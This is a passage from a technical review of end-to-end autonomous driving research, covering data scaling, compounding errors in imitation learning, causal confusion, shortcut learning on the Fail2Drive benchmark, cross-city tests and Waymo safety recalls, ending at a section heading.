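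No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The Waymo result is good evidence that scale helps a planner that is given the positions of everything around it, but weaker evidence about a function that has to work from camera images.

### Adding the data that the function lacks

An extra thousand hours of driving from the same fleet mostly repeats what the network already handles. Zheng and colleagues therefore picked two types of scenario that it handled badly and increased their share of the training data while keeping the total volume constant. One type, judging by its label, is a lane change onto a side road. Its error fell from 0.788 with 4,972 examples to 0.711 with 7,218 and 0.529 with 21,836. The other type is joining a main road from a side road. Its error fell from 0.786 with 643 examples to 0.653 with 1,485 and 0.593 with 2,569.

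Each doubling of a type's own examples thus cut its error by roughly 13 to 17 per cent, close to the cut in average error from doubling the whole dataset. But adding examples of a single type takes far less data. If the lane changes improved only at the average rate, cutting their error from 0.788 to 0.529 would take about eight times the whole dataset. Zheng and colleagues drew on a dataset of 2 million demonstrations for this experiment, so that would mean more than 14 million extra ones. The targeted approach needed about 17,000. These are open-loop errors, and two types are a small sample, but an advantage this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

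Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) automate the selection of training data in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their method divides the available data into domains, fits a scaling law to each and repeatedly adds data from the domain with the largest predicted gain. They report better scores than several other selection methods with up to 80 per cent less data.

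In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate whether training on each demonstration would help a given network. A network trained only on real recordings scored 84.8 out of 100 on a NAVSIM test set. Adding a large pool of synthetic demonstrations raised the score to 85.5. Adding a random quarter of the pool raised it to 85.7, so the other three quarters contributed nothing on balance. Adding the quarter that their method selected raised it to 88.3. The ranking of the demonstrations also changed markedly between types of planner, so a demonstration's value depends on the network being trained.

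Targeted data collection depends on knowing what is missing. Zheng and colleagues could improve performance on two weak scenario types because both were already in their recordings and their tests had shown the weakness.

### Leaving two scenario types out

In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained the network without two of the 23 scenario types and then tested it on those two: steering around an obstacle at motorway speed and waiting to turn. The remaining 21 types included fast driving, steering around obstacles at low speed, turning, and queuing at red lights, so each withheld type combined elements of these in a new way. The researchers also excluded any test scenario that overlapped with one of the other types.

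When trained on 50,000 demonstrations, the network made larger errors on the two withheld scenario types than on similar types in its training data. This gap narrowed quickly as the training set grew to 700,000 and then 2 million demonstrations. For the obstacle on the motorway, the error even fell below that of the similar types. More data from other scenario types evidently helped the network combine what it had learned. This is among the most direct evidence that driving functions can cope with new combinations.

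That evidence comes only from open-loop tests, which are easier here than they look because the network's inputs include the car's recent motion. If a test moment falls after the human driver has begun to swerve, the input already contains the start of the correct path, whereas a car that drives itself has to begin the swerve unaided. The comparison between types is also imperfect, because an error in metres depends on speed and on how much the path bends, and these vary by type.

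The two withheld types also contained no new elements. KE:SAI's *Talks* describes a large drop in performance on Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark that does have unfamiliar objects and scenarios.

### Data volume or training recipe?

In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* presented a camera-only network with 68 million parameters, along with all its data and code. The network trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in under a day, on one machine with eight graphics processors. The developers report that it drives better in the AlpaSim simulator than Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA trained on 80,000 hours of selected recordings. They also report that it roughly matches the best comparable imitation-trained networks on six benchmarks, without any adjustment between tests.

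KE:SAI credits a training recipe that discourages shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data but are not the reason it is right. One such cue is the car's current speed. In ordinary driving, speed usually changes little over the next few seconds, so a network can learn to predict that the car will keep its current speed. A network that relies on this brakes too late when the car in front slows down. The other cue is the set of target points that mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Steering towards these points is easier than interpreting the image, and a network may do so even when a point lies off the road. More recordings of the same kind would remove neither shortcut, because both cues would predict the right action just as well in the new recordings.

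The recipe therefore withholds at first the inputs that the network could use as shortcuts. In the first stage, the network learns only to perceive the scene. In the second, it learns to plan and receives the speed, but no target points. The third stage adds three target points, but training drops each one with a probability of 91 per cent, so about three quarters of the examples have none. The planner is also trained with a method that can represent several possible paths. At a fork where some drivers went left and others right, a network that learns a single path by minimising average error may steer between the two.

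The comparison with Alpamayo 1 doesn't settle whether data volume or training recipe matters more, because the two models also differ in many other ways. KE:SAI also organises the AlpaSim challenge with NVIDIA, and its training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. That may have given it the kind of home advantage that Gao and colleagues observed in their junction tests. Its headline comparison includes Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 but not the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA says has 34 billion parameters. An experiment within the project is more informative because it isolates one part of the recipe. With the same amount of computation and no extra data, KE:SAI got better results by adding target points late than by supplying them from the start.

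Some developers no longer train their systems to imitate recorded human driving. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trains a planner by reinforcement learning in simulations built from real recordings, then teaches a camera-based network to reproduce the planner's paths. It reports leading results on three benchmarks. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) describes simulated drivers that learn from encounters with one another on synthetic maps, and reports near-best scores on planning benchmarks for which they had not trained. According to KE:SAI's summary of a lecture by Andreas Geiger, reinforcement learning in re-simulated dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45 per cent, equivalent to the effect of 14 times more data in the initial training.

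All of these figures come from people assessing their own systems, but those people agree that a function can learn more from an hour of training on the consequences of its own actions than from an hour of someone else's driving. Volume still matters for perception, which Wang argues benefits from massive and varied visual data. His network needed fewer human driving examples, but it builds on several general-purpose image models, so it still relied on a lot of data overall.

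### Why the average does not predict the rare case

Like the true risk, the error in a scaling law is an average that ordinary scenarios dominate. Suppose a function's error is 0.5 metres in ordinary scenarios and 5 metres in a rare kind that makes up one scenario in a thousand. The average is 0.5045 metres. If 40 times as much data halves the error in ordinary scenarios but leaves it unchanged in the rare kind, the average falls to about 0.255 metres, and a power law through the two averages has an exponent of −0.185. If the error in the rare kind had also halved, the exponent would have been −0.188. No driving study measures its exponent precisely enough to tell these apart, so the fitted curve would look equally good in both cases.

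Averages also hide differences between manoeuvres in real results, though on a smaller scale. Lane keeping makes up 91.8 per cent of the driving in Naumann and colleagues' data. With 8,192 hours of training data, the error at the end of the plan was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 metres for turns, and each error followed a different curve as the data grew. Adding two side cameras hardly changed the network's overall error, so a developer who looked only at the average might have left them out. But on the dataset where Naumann and colleagues measured manoeuvres separately, the cameras improved lane changes and turns by 4 to 5 per cent.

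An average score can rise while an important component of it gets worse. When Xu and colleagues added the full synthetic pool, the total score rose by 0.7 points, largely because the car made more progress along its route, but the score for staying within the drivable area fell from 96.3 to 95.3.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained simple classifiers to read other vehicles' future positions from their networks' internal values. With more training data, the imitation network represented these positions better, but mainly for simple behaviour such as driving straight. It also became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions the networks still registered the dangerous vehicle too late.

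How well a function handles a rare situation depends partly on how many examples of it the training data contains, and partly on how much the function can carry over from other situations. The exponent for the whole dataset measures neither. Suppose a kind of situation occurs once in 10 million demonstrations. The 4 million that Zheng and colleagues collected probably contain no example of it. The 160 million that would halve the average error would contain about 16, but their network was still weak at joining a main road from a side road with 643 examples.

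## Why can a function that predicts well still drive badly?

When a function drives, each of its errors affects the situation it faces next. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the left on a straight road. A second later the car is twenty centimetres from the line the recorded drivers followed, so the camera image differs a little from all the training images. The next steering command is then likely to be a little worse and to take the car further away. Tampuu and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator always drove near the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of getting back there from the edge. A function can therefore get into a situation missing from its training data even on an empty street that the fleet has recorded many times.

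### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Divide a drive into *T* steps. In each step the function picks an action, and the step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it is on it. Let ε be the probability that the function picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Then

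expected cost when the function drives ≤ expected cost when the demonstrator drives + *T*²ε

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the extra cost can reach 10, so the car could spend a tenth of the average drive off the road. If an error had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most *T*ε, or 0.1.

*T* is squared because a longer drive offers more opportunities for a first error and more time for its effects to add up. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives this informally. The function makes its first error at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If it is completely lost from then on, it adds a cost of 1 at each of the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. For the numbers above, the expected total is about 4.9, roughly half the bound. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret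 Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the extra cost does grow with *T*² in some problems. The bound is uninformative for long drives, because at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, *T*²ε is 1,000, the cost of being off the road the whole time.

### Corrections where the function goes wrong

The pessimistic part of the derivation is "completely lost from then on". Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to make it untrue:

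1. The demonstrator drives, and engineers train a first function on the recordings.
2. The function drives, and the demonstrator states what they would have done in each situation it gets into.
3. Engineers add these answers to the dataset, train a new function on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The bound then depends on *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A function with error rate ε in the situations that *it* gets into has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε. If the demonstrator can undo any mistake within five steps, *u* is at most 5, and the bound for the numbers above drops from 10 to 0.5. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger produces a function whose extra cost is within a constant of such a bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*.

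The improvement depends on ε and *u*. The ε in the new bound covers a wider range of situations, including awkward ones, so it may be higher than before. *u* is small only if mistakes are reversible. When one wrong action puts the car in a ditch, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the new bound is then no better than the old one.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A simple function set the steering five times a second from a small image. Training it on more laps by the human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and none contained a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 examples, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a function trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the demonstrator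 had always jumped from some distance away and the data contained no examples of standing right in front of one.

The method is harder to use with real cars because someone has to let a half-trained function drive while they keep supplying the right action, or take over when it errs. Tampuu and colleagues object that this is expensive and that the function can fail in an unlimited number of ways.

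### When plain imitation is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that imitation from recordings alone is not inherently inferior, although many researchers had interpreted the quadratic bound that way. The bound uses only the average error rate, and the same average can do very different amounts of damage depending on how the errors are spread across drives. Suppose again that drives last 100 steps, the error rate is one step in 1,000 and a single error can ruin a whole drive. If every tenth drive contains one wrong step, the average is up to 10 ruined steps per drive. If instead one drive in 1,000 is wrong from start to finish, the average is only 0.1.

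Foster and colleagues therefore look at the share of drives in which the function and the demonstrator ever differ. Up to the first difference both are in the same situations, so this share is the same whichever of them is driving, and recordings are a fair basis for estimating it. For a set of *K* functions and *n* recorded drives, the extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8*R* · ln(2*K*/δ) / *n*

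where *R* is the highest possible cost of one drive. The length of the drive matters only through *R*. If every step can cost 1, then *R* = *T*, and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse relative to the demonstrator. As a numerical guarantee, though, the formula suffers from the same weakness as the bounds of learning theory. For a network that compresses to 100 kB and four million recorded drives, it gives 1.1 times *R*, which is no limit at all.

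The result also depends on four conditions. Most developers could meet the first two, which are to train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a function more the lower the probability it gave to the recorded action, and to use the same weights at every step. Human driving hardly meets the other two. The set of functions must contain one that acts exactly like the demonstrator, and the demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation. A human driver reacts to sirens and to things seen over the shoulder, which a front camera does not capture, so no function of the camera image can match the driver exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the set lacks the demonstrator, performance under this loss can again get worse as drives get longer. If the demonstrator's choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that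 the number of drives needed can still grow with *T*².

### Steering is not a choice between two buttons

All these results count an action as wrong if it differs at all from the demonstrator's. That makes sense for a game with a few buttons, but a steering angle is continuous. A network could steer within a hundredth of a degree of the demonstrator every time and never match exactly, so ε would be 1 and the bound *T*²ε would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures the size of the errors and finds that they can grow exponentially.

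In one constructed family of control problems, disturbances die out by themselves, with or without the demonstrator at the controls, and a learner can imitate the demonstrator's actions with a small error on the states the demonstrator visits. Yet for any training method that returns a smooth function of the current state, there is a problem in the family where the function's error when it controls the system is at least proportional to 1.05^*T* times that small error, up to a ceiling, where *T* is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^*T* is about 131 over 100 steps and more than 17,000 over 200.

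In a simplified example, two steering rules agree on the centre line, but one shrinks the car's distance from the line by 5 per cent per step and the other increases it by 5 per cent. After 100 steps, an initial offset of one centimetre becomes less than a tenth of a millimetre under the first rule and about 1.3 metres under the second. The two rules are hard to tell apart from recordings of someone who hardly ever leaves the line. In the actual proof, the uncertainty is about the vehicle. The same rule steadies one vehicle and destabilises another, and the demonstrations do not show which of the two the learner has.

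This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that cars belong to the family. The proof also has encouraging exceptions, several of which are things developers already do. It doesn't cover networks that commit to several actions at a time, or those that choose randomly among actions in a way that depends strongly on the situation, as diffusion models can. Nor does it hold if the demonstrations are spread out widely enough. But if the vehicle itself amplifies disturbances, errors grow exponentially for every method that learns only from the demonstrator's normal driving.

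*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for two of these exceptions. Committing to a sufficiently long run of actions prevents errors from growing exponentially when disturbances die out without any feedback. A car that receives raw steering commands does not meet this condition, because if it points slightly left with its wheels straight, it drifts further and further left. A car that receives a path, and has a separate controller to keep it on that path, comes closer to meeting it. Committing to a run of actions also makes the car respond later to anything that happens during the run.

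When a vehicle's errors are harder to correct, researchers can add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording and train the function on the actions the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the vehicle off course, so the recordings include recoveries. Researchers have proved that this suffices without DAgger's repeated rounds, provided that the demonstrator can recover from such pushes. On a simulated running robot, training with enough noise worked about as well as methods that use repeated rounds. Tampuu and colleagues warn that adding noise may be too dangerous on public roads.

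### The right action for the wrong reason

Some functions drive badly because they rely on the same cues that let them predict well. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can learn to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. This rule almost always matches what the driver did in the recordings. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts braking.

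In the most common form of causal confusion, the function repeats the demonstrator's last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then accelerates for 30 seconds, a recording at ten frames a second has 600 frames. A function that always repeats the previous action is wrong in only one of them, so it is 99.8 per cent accurate, but it would wait at the light forever. The problem arises when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the function can work out the last one from its inputs. It can do this without a dashboard light, for instance by comparing two successive images.

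To isolate the cause, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple games and control tasks. In the Atari games, one network saw the normal screen and the other saw the same screen with a small symbol showing the previous action. Both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, and in Pong the network with the symbol did so slightly better. When the networks played, those with the symbol needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. The symbol must have caused this, because nothing else differed between the networks.

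De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another team's driving experiment in the near-photorealistic video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks of the same design learned from overhead images, and one also received the car's past path as input.

| | Without past path | With past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
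| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The collision counts vary a lot between runs, so the doubling is approximate. But interventions also more than doubled, and a developer who chose the network with the lower prediction error would have picked the one that drove worse.

Wen and colleagues tested whether imitators repeat themselves. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once for the demonstrator and once for the imitator. The imitator's actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's in all six simulated robot tasks, and more predictable imitators tended to perform worse. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

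Removing the history is not a good solution, because a single image does not show how fast the car in front is going. Wen and colleagues keep the history, but train the network so that a second network can learn no more about the previous action from its internal values than the next action already reveals. The KE:SAI network that beat Alpamayo 1 in simulation also receives an image from one second earlier, and relies on its staged training to avoid the copycat problem.

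### Which unseen situations the remedies remove

The easiest remedy is to alter the recordings. Developers shift and rotate camera images as if the car had drifted, and pair them with the steering command that would bring it back. Tampuu and colleagues report that this has been enough to stop errors accumulating in lane keeping. Developers can simulate more extreme departures when the inputs describe the scene from above. ChauffeurNet, a system that plans from such inputs, trained on artificial departures that included collisions and driving off the road. Altered recordings cover positions around the demonstrator's path, but other road users still behave as they did in the original recording, so the data doesn't show how a cyclist would have reacted if the car had braked two seconds later.

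A simulator can show this, to the extent that its cyclists are realistic. It also makes DAgger practical, because a program can replace the human demonstrator. Tampuu and colleagues describe work by Chen and others, who first trained a teacher with access to the simulator's true map. The teacher then supplied the right action at every moment while a camera-only network drove, which worked much better than learning from the original demonstrations. Such training covers the situations that the network's own mistakes lead to, including those too dangerous to stage on a road. However, it leaves out whatever the simulator lacks, and the network also learns the teacher's errors.

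Reinforcement learning trains a function with rewards instead of a teacher's answers. A function that repeats its last action at a green light stays stopped and receives a low reward, so training discourages this copying. Andreas Geiger reported a 45 per cent cut in collisions, which suggests that the effect on driving is large, though more than half of the collisions remained. The reward also has to reflect good driving. If it counts progress and collisions but not how close the car passes to a pedestrian, the function isn't trained to leave more room than it needs to avoid a collision.

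In self-play, as in OpenGigaflow, simulated drivers learn by training against one another. They can produce merges and stand-offs that no fleet has recorded, and each driver has to cope with the others' mistakes. Training therefore covers many combinations of manoeuvres that would otherwise be unseen. But drivers that have only met each other may settle on conventions that people do not share, such as who gives way in a narrow street. Self-play also won't include a police officer waving traffic through a red light unless someone has added one to the simulator.

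## What happens in situations absent from the training data?

To test a driving function in a situation absent from its training data, a tester has to know what the data contain. Outsiders seldom know this about a commercial system. This is easier in a simulator, which comes with a fixed set of vehicles, obstacles and events, so anything a tester adds is new to a function trained only on the original set. But in CARLA, the dominant simulator in closed-loop driving research, researchers usually test functions on the same kinds of scenario they trained them on, so a high score may reflect memorised patterns. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) changed those scenarios and measured how much worse functions drove.

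### One change per route

They built 100 pairs of short routes in a simulated town of 100 square kilometres. The two routes in a pair share the same stretch of road, traffic and destination. One contains only standard CARLA content, and the other differs from it in one deliberate respect. If a function drives well on the familiar route and badly on the changed one, the change is the likely reason. The changes belong to 17 new classes of scenario, in four groups:

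- *Braking for something unfamiliar* (five classes). An animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, the car in front brakes without brake lights, snow or stickers cover part of a stop sign, an ordinary car instead of an emergency vehicle takes the right of way, or a pedestrian steps out from behind an unusual object.
- *Steering round something unfamiliar* (three classes). A parked car stands at an odd angle, a construction site lacks some of its usual parts, or objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles block the lane.
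- *Behaving in a new way* (four classes). Vehicles or hay bales block the whole road, a wall stands across it, pedestrians walk along the lane, or a pedestrian crosses while the car is passing a construction site.
- *Ignoring something irrelevant* (five classes). Examples are a construction site in the opposite lane, a crowd on the pavement, and a picture of a child on a bus stop.

The benchmark therefore mixes new combinations with new elements. A pedestrian at a construction site is a new combination, because the training scenarios contain both, but only separately. A crocodile is a new element. So is a completely blocked road, because no training scenario required the car to stop and wait a minute for an obstacle to disappear. A construction site without its cones fits neither category well, because everything in it is familiar and only the usual cones are missing.

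Seven learned models drove the routes, with three runs each. Gerstenecker and colleagues recorded the success rate and a driving score that falls with each infraction, and combined the two:

combined score = 2 × success rate × driving score / (success rate + driving score)

A model that never succeeds has a combined score of zero, however far it gets.

The success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. SimLingo, a driving model built on a network that processes both images and language, succeeded on 79.3 per cent of the familiar routes and 55.0 per cent of the changed ones, a relative drop of 30.6 per cent. A model's drop can be small simply because its success rate was already low on the familiar routes. Orion, another language-based model, dropped by only 11.5 per cent, but it had failed on almost half of the familiar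 routes.

### Braking transfers better than steering

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models with a combined score above 70 on the familiar routes. The table's last four columns give the relative change in the combined score for each group of scenarios.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | New behaviour | Steering round | Braking | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
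| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | −46.6% | −27.1% | −5.6% | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | −64.2% | −32.2% | −9.0% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and laser ranging | 80.8 | 67.5 | −43.9% | −30.6% | −7.8% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of objects | 86.4 | 64.8 | −59.7% | −44.4% | −6.2% | −13.7% |
| Average | | | | −53.6% | −33.6% | −7.2% | −4.4% |

The drop of 53.6 per cent reflects both how unfamiliar the scenarios are and how much harder they are than an empty road. In three of the four classes that require new behaviour (the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane), the familiar route used for comparison is empty, so the car only has to follow the road. A model trained on blocked roads might still do worse on them than on empty ones.

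The comparison between braking and steering is fairer, because the familiar route in those pairs contains an ordinary version of the same task. The models' scores fell by 7.2 per cent when the reason to brake was unfamiliar and by 33.6 per cent when the obstacle to steer round was unfamiliar. Steering round an obstacle is also harder to begin with, because the car has to leave its lane, often with oncoming traffic, and return to it. Judging by the table's percentages and the scores behind them, the four models scored only about 56 to 68 in the steering group even with familiar obstacles.

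Better perception alone would not have solved the problem. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, was the best learned model on the familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones. SimLingo was pretrained on images and text, but its overall drop was still the largest among the models that use sensors.

### Driving on towards a blocked road

When vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT's combined score fell by 69.5 per cent and TransFuser++'s by 26.7 per cent. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way, planned to continue at full speed and hit it. The training scenarios probably explain this, since every obstacle in them left room to pass and a function could fit the data perfectly without learning to wait at a barrier.

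The wall produced the worst result, with all four models' scores falling from around 100 to zero. In four of the five cases, the wall had a full-size photograph of a road on it, and SimLingo followed the road in the photograph and identified a car there. But the photograph can't be the whole explanation, because the models also scored zero in the fifth case, which had no such photograph, and TransFuser++ had laser measurements of a solid surface ahead.

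Pedestrians walking along the lane caused a different kind of error. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it had a collision in 87 per cent of the runs. It slowed down, but its generated description often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It had learned to follow vehicles and apparently treated the pedestrians as a vehicle. Several models drove too close behind the group and hit someone when the group paused.

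Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that in unfamiliar situations the models revert to behaviour learned in training, usually lane following. None had a general strategy of stopping or waiting under uncertainty.

### Cones, warning signs and other shortcuts

The construction sites are the clearest evidence of shortcuts. A standard CARLA construction site has a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones, and the car has to change lanes to get past. The rules "change lanes if there are cones" and "change lanes if something blocks the lane" both fit every such scene. A tester can tell them apart by removing the cones from a blocked lane or by putting something that resembles a cone beside a free lane.

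PlanT failed both tests. When the researchers removed the cones and left only the warning sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to zero, although the simulator still gave it the obstacle's position. When they placed a single mailbox on the centre line, where a cone would stand at a construction site, PlanT swerved although its lane was free. It also swerved for a construction site that was not in its way. A function that responded to blocked lanes would have driven around the obstacle in the first case and stayed in its lane in the other two.

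TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead. Without the sign, its score on construction sites fell from 33.2 to zero, while SimLingo's fell from 75.7 to 56.1. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each version of a construction site accounts for only a few runs, and a fall from 100 to zero is only a rough estimate. The mailbox and cone results still support the same explanation for PlanT, and its developers had already noticed its sensitivity to cones in open-loop tests.

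Other classes showed similar associations. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the right of way from the car under test. When an ordinary car took it, SimLingo and PlanT collided with that car more often. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ tended to predict that a parked car stood at the usual angle, regardless of its actual angle. With unfamiliar objects in the lane, all four models' scores dropped to between 11 and 23, even though the objects were plainly visible to the cameras and the laser scanner. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar visual style probably did not cause the drop.

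Unlike the copycat problem, these shortcuts can go undetected in a closed-loop test on familiar scenarios. PlanT's dependence on cones did not harm its closed-loop driving until someone removed the cones, so developers who had tested it only on standard construction sites would have seen a perfect score.

### Unfamiliar situations that the models handled

The models coped with many of the changes. Three of the four stopped at altered stop signs as reliably as before. SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent, mainly because it stopped too far from the line. The simulator counts this as an infraction, but it is seldom dangerous on a road.

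HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD drew its detection box around the animal's legs. It had evidently learned a visual cue for pedestrians that also applies to some animals. This is useful, but a developer could not have predicted from the training data alone which animals the cue would apply to.

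The models also ignored most irrelevant objects, though PlanT made some needless swerves. PlanT and SimLingo drove about 10 per cent more slowly in such scenes. Overall, changing an object's appearance did little to worsen the driving when the object kept its usual size and posture and the right response stayed the same. Gerstenecker and colleagues call this a promising sign, at least within CARLA.

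### How far the simulated results apply

PDMLite-F2D, a driver built from hand-written rules, also drove the routes, and its combined score fell only from 96.3 to 94.6. The researchers had extended an existing rule-based driver specifically to handle the new scenarios, which the learned models had never encountered, so the result is not evidence that rules generalise better than learned functions. It does show that a driver that knows the true state of the simulator can solve the scenarios, but recognising that a photograph of a road is a wall may be much harder for a camera-only system.

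CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. Calling it necessary is too strong in general, because a network trained on real camera images might drive badly in CARLA because of its graphics and still drive well on a street.

The size of the drops is even less transferable. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose scenarios to expose weaknesses and did not weight them by how often they occur, so the 22.8 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how often a car on the road will fail. CARLA also has a small stock of objects, which makes shortcuts unusually reliable there. Real recordings contain counterexamples to PlanT's rule, such as cones beside open lanes and obstacles without cones. But they will also have their own regularities,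 and in rare situations there may be too few counterexamples to stop a model from relying on them. The experiment is good evidence that a model can succeed in closed-loop driving by using a shortcut, but weaker evidence about which shortcuts a commercial system has learned.

### Ordinary streets in another city

Most unseen situations are far less strange than a photograph of a road on a wall. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested functions on ordinary scenes in a simulator that reconstructs real drives from recordings made in Singapore and Boston. Each scene is based on 20 seconds of driving, and other road users replay their recorded movements.

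Lin and colleagues mainly aimed to improve existing planners without retraining them. They let each planner drive in the Singapore scenes, altered its plans by turning, shortening or slightly disturbing them, and recorded the consequences. The recordings thus included the results of each planner's own mistakes. They used these data to train an adapter, which proposes corrections to the planner's path, and a second network, which estimates how well each corrected path will turn out. In the tests, the car followed the best of 20 proposals.

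Lin and colleagues then compared 70 of the Singapore scenes with 70 Boston scenes that they had left out of the adapter's training data. They also tested ten dangerous scenes in which another vehicle deliberately obstructs the car, for example by cutting in. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress along the route with safety and comfort.

| Function | Singapore | Boston | Dangerous scenes |
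|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, pretrained | 19.4 | 22.2 | 4.5 |
| VAD, pretrained | 31.9 | 29.3 | 16.0 |
| LTF, pretrained | 46.7 | 41.9 | 24.2 |
| UniAD with adapter | 66.4 | 60.9 | 70.4 |
| VAD with adapter | 67.0 | 61.2 | 74.7 |
| LTF with adapter | 60.0 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| Diffusion planner trained on the Singapore data | 45.1 | 35.1 | 13.1 |

The pretrained planners did about as well in Boston as in Singapore, but this is limited evidence that they generalise. "Unseen" refers to the adapter's training data, and the planners themselves may have trained on some of the Boston scenes, which belong to nuScenes, a public dataset that developers of such planners commonly use. The planners also scored low in both cities, so their scores had little room to fall.

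The adapters are a better test because they had certainly not trained on the Boston scenes. Their planners lost only 5 to 9 per cent. Lin and colleagues also trained three further functions on the Singapore data alone, with conflicting results. The diffusion planner lost 22 per cent and a very simple network lost about half of its already low score, but a plain imitation network improved slightly. Testing in a new city also changes more than the sample of scenes, since traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, but each scene still consists of everyday traffic.

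The results from Lin and colleagues' dangerous scenes are harder to interpret. The pretrained planners did much worse in them than on ordinary streets, but an aggressive driver makes a scene more difficult whether or not the training data included one. The adapted versions of UniAD and VAD scored higher in these scenes than in ordinary ones, which suggests they coped well with the manoeuvres, although ten scenes are too few for a firm conclusion. This study and Zheng and colleagues' open-loop test on two withheld types of scenario support the view that a fair amount of what a function learns can carry over to ordinary traffic in a new setting. Neither study included unknown objects or required a kind of behaviour that was missing from the training data.

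### Three recalls on public roads

Real roads supply situations that no simulator designer thought of, but outsiders cannot compare them with a company's training data. Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented example. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update can fix it. Waymo filed three such reports within seven months, on school buses (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway construction (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

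| | Stopped school buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| What the cars did | Drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or stop arm out | Slowed for deep water on faster roads, but did not stop | Entered construction zones and drove through them at speed |
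| What Waymo changed | Software that no longer puts clearing the way for other vehicles above waiting for the bus | Limits on where and in what weather the cars drive, with a final remedy still in development | Software that recognises the zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car, plus more remote assistance |

Waymo stated in each report that 100 per cent of the vehicles had the defect. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so one unforeseen situation can affect a whole fleet on the same day.

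### Stopped school buses

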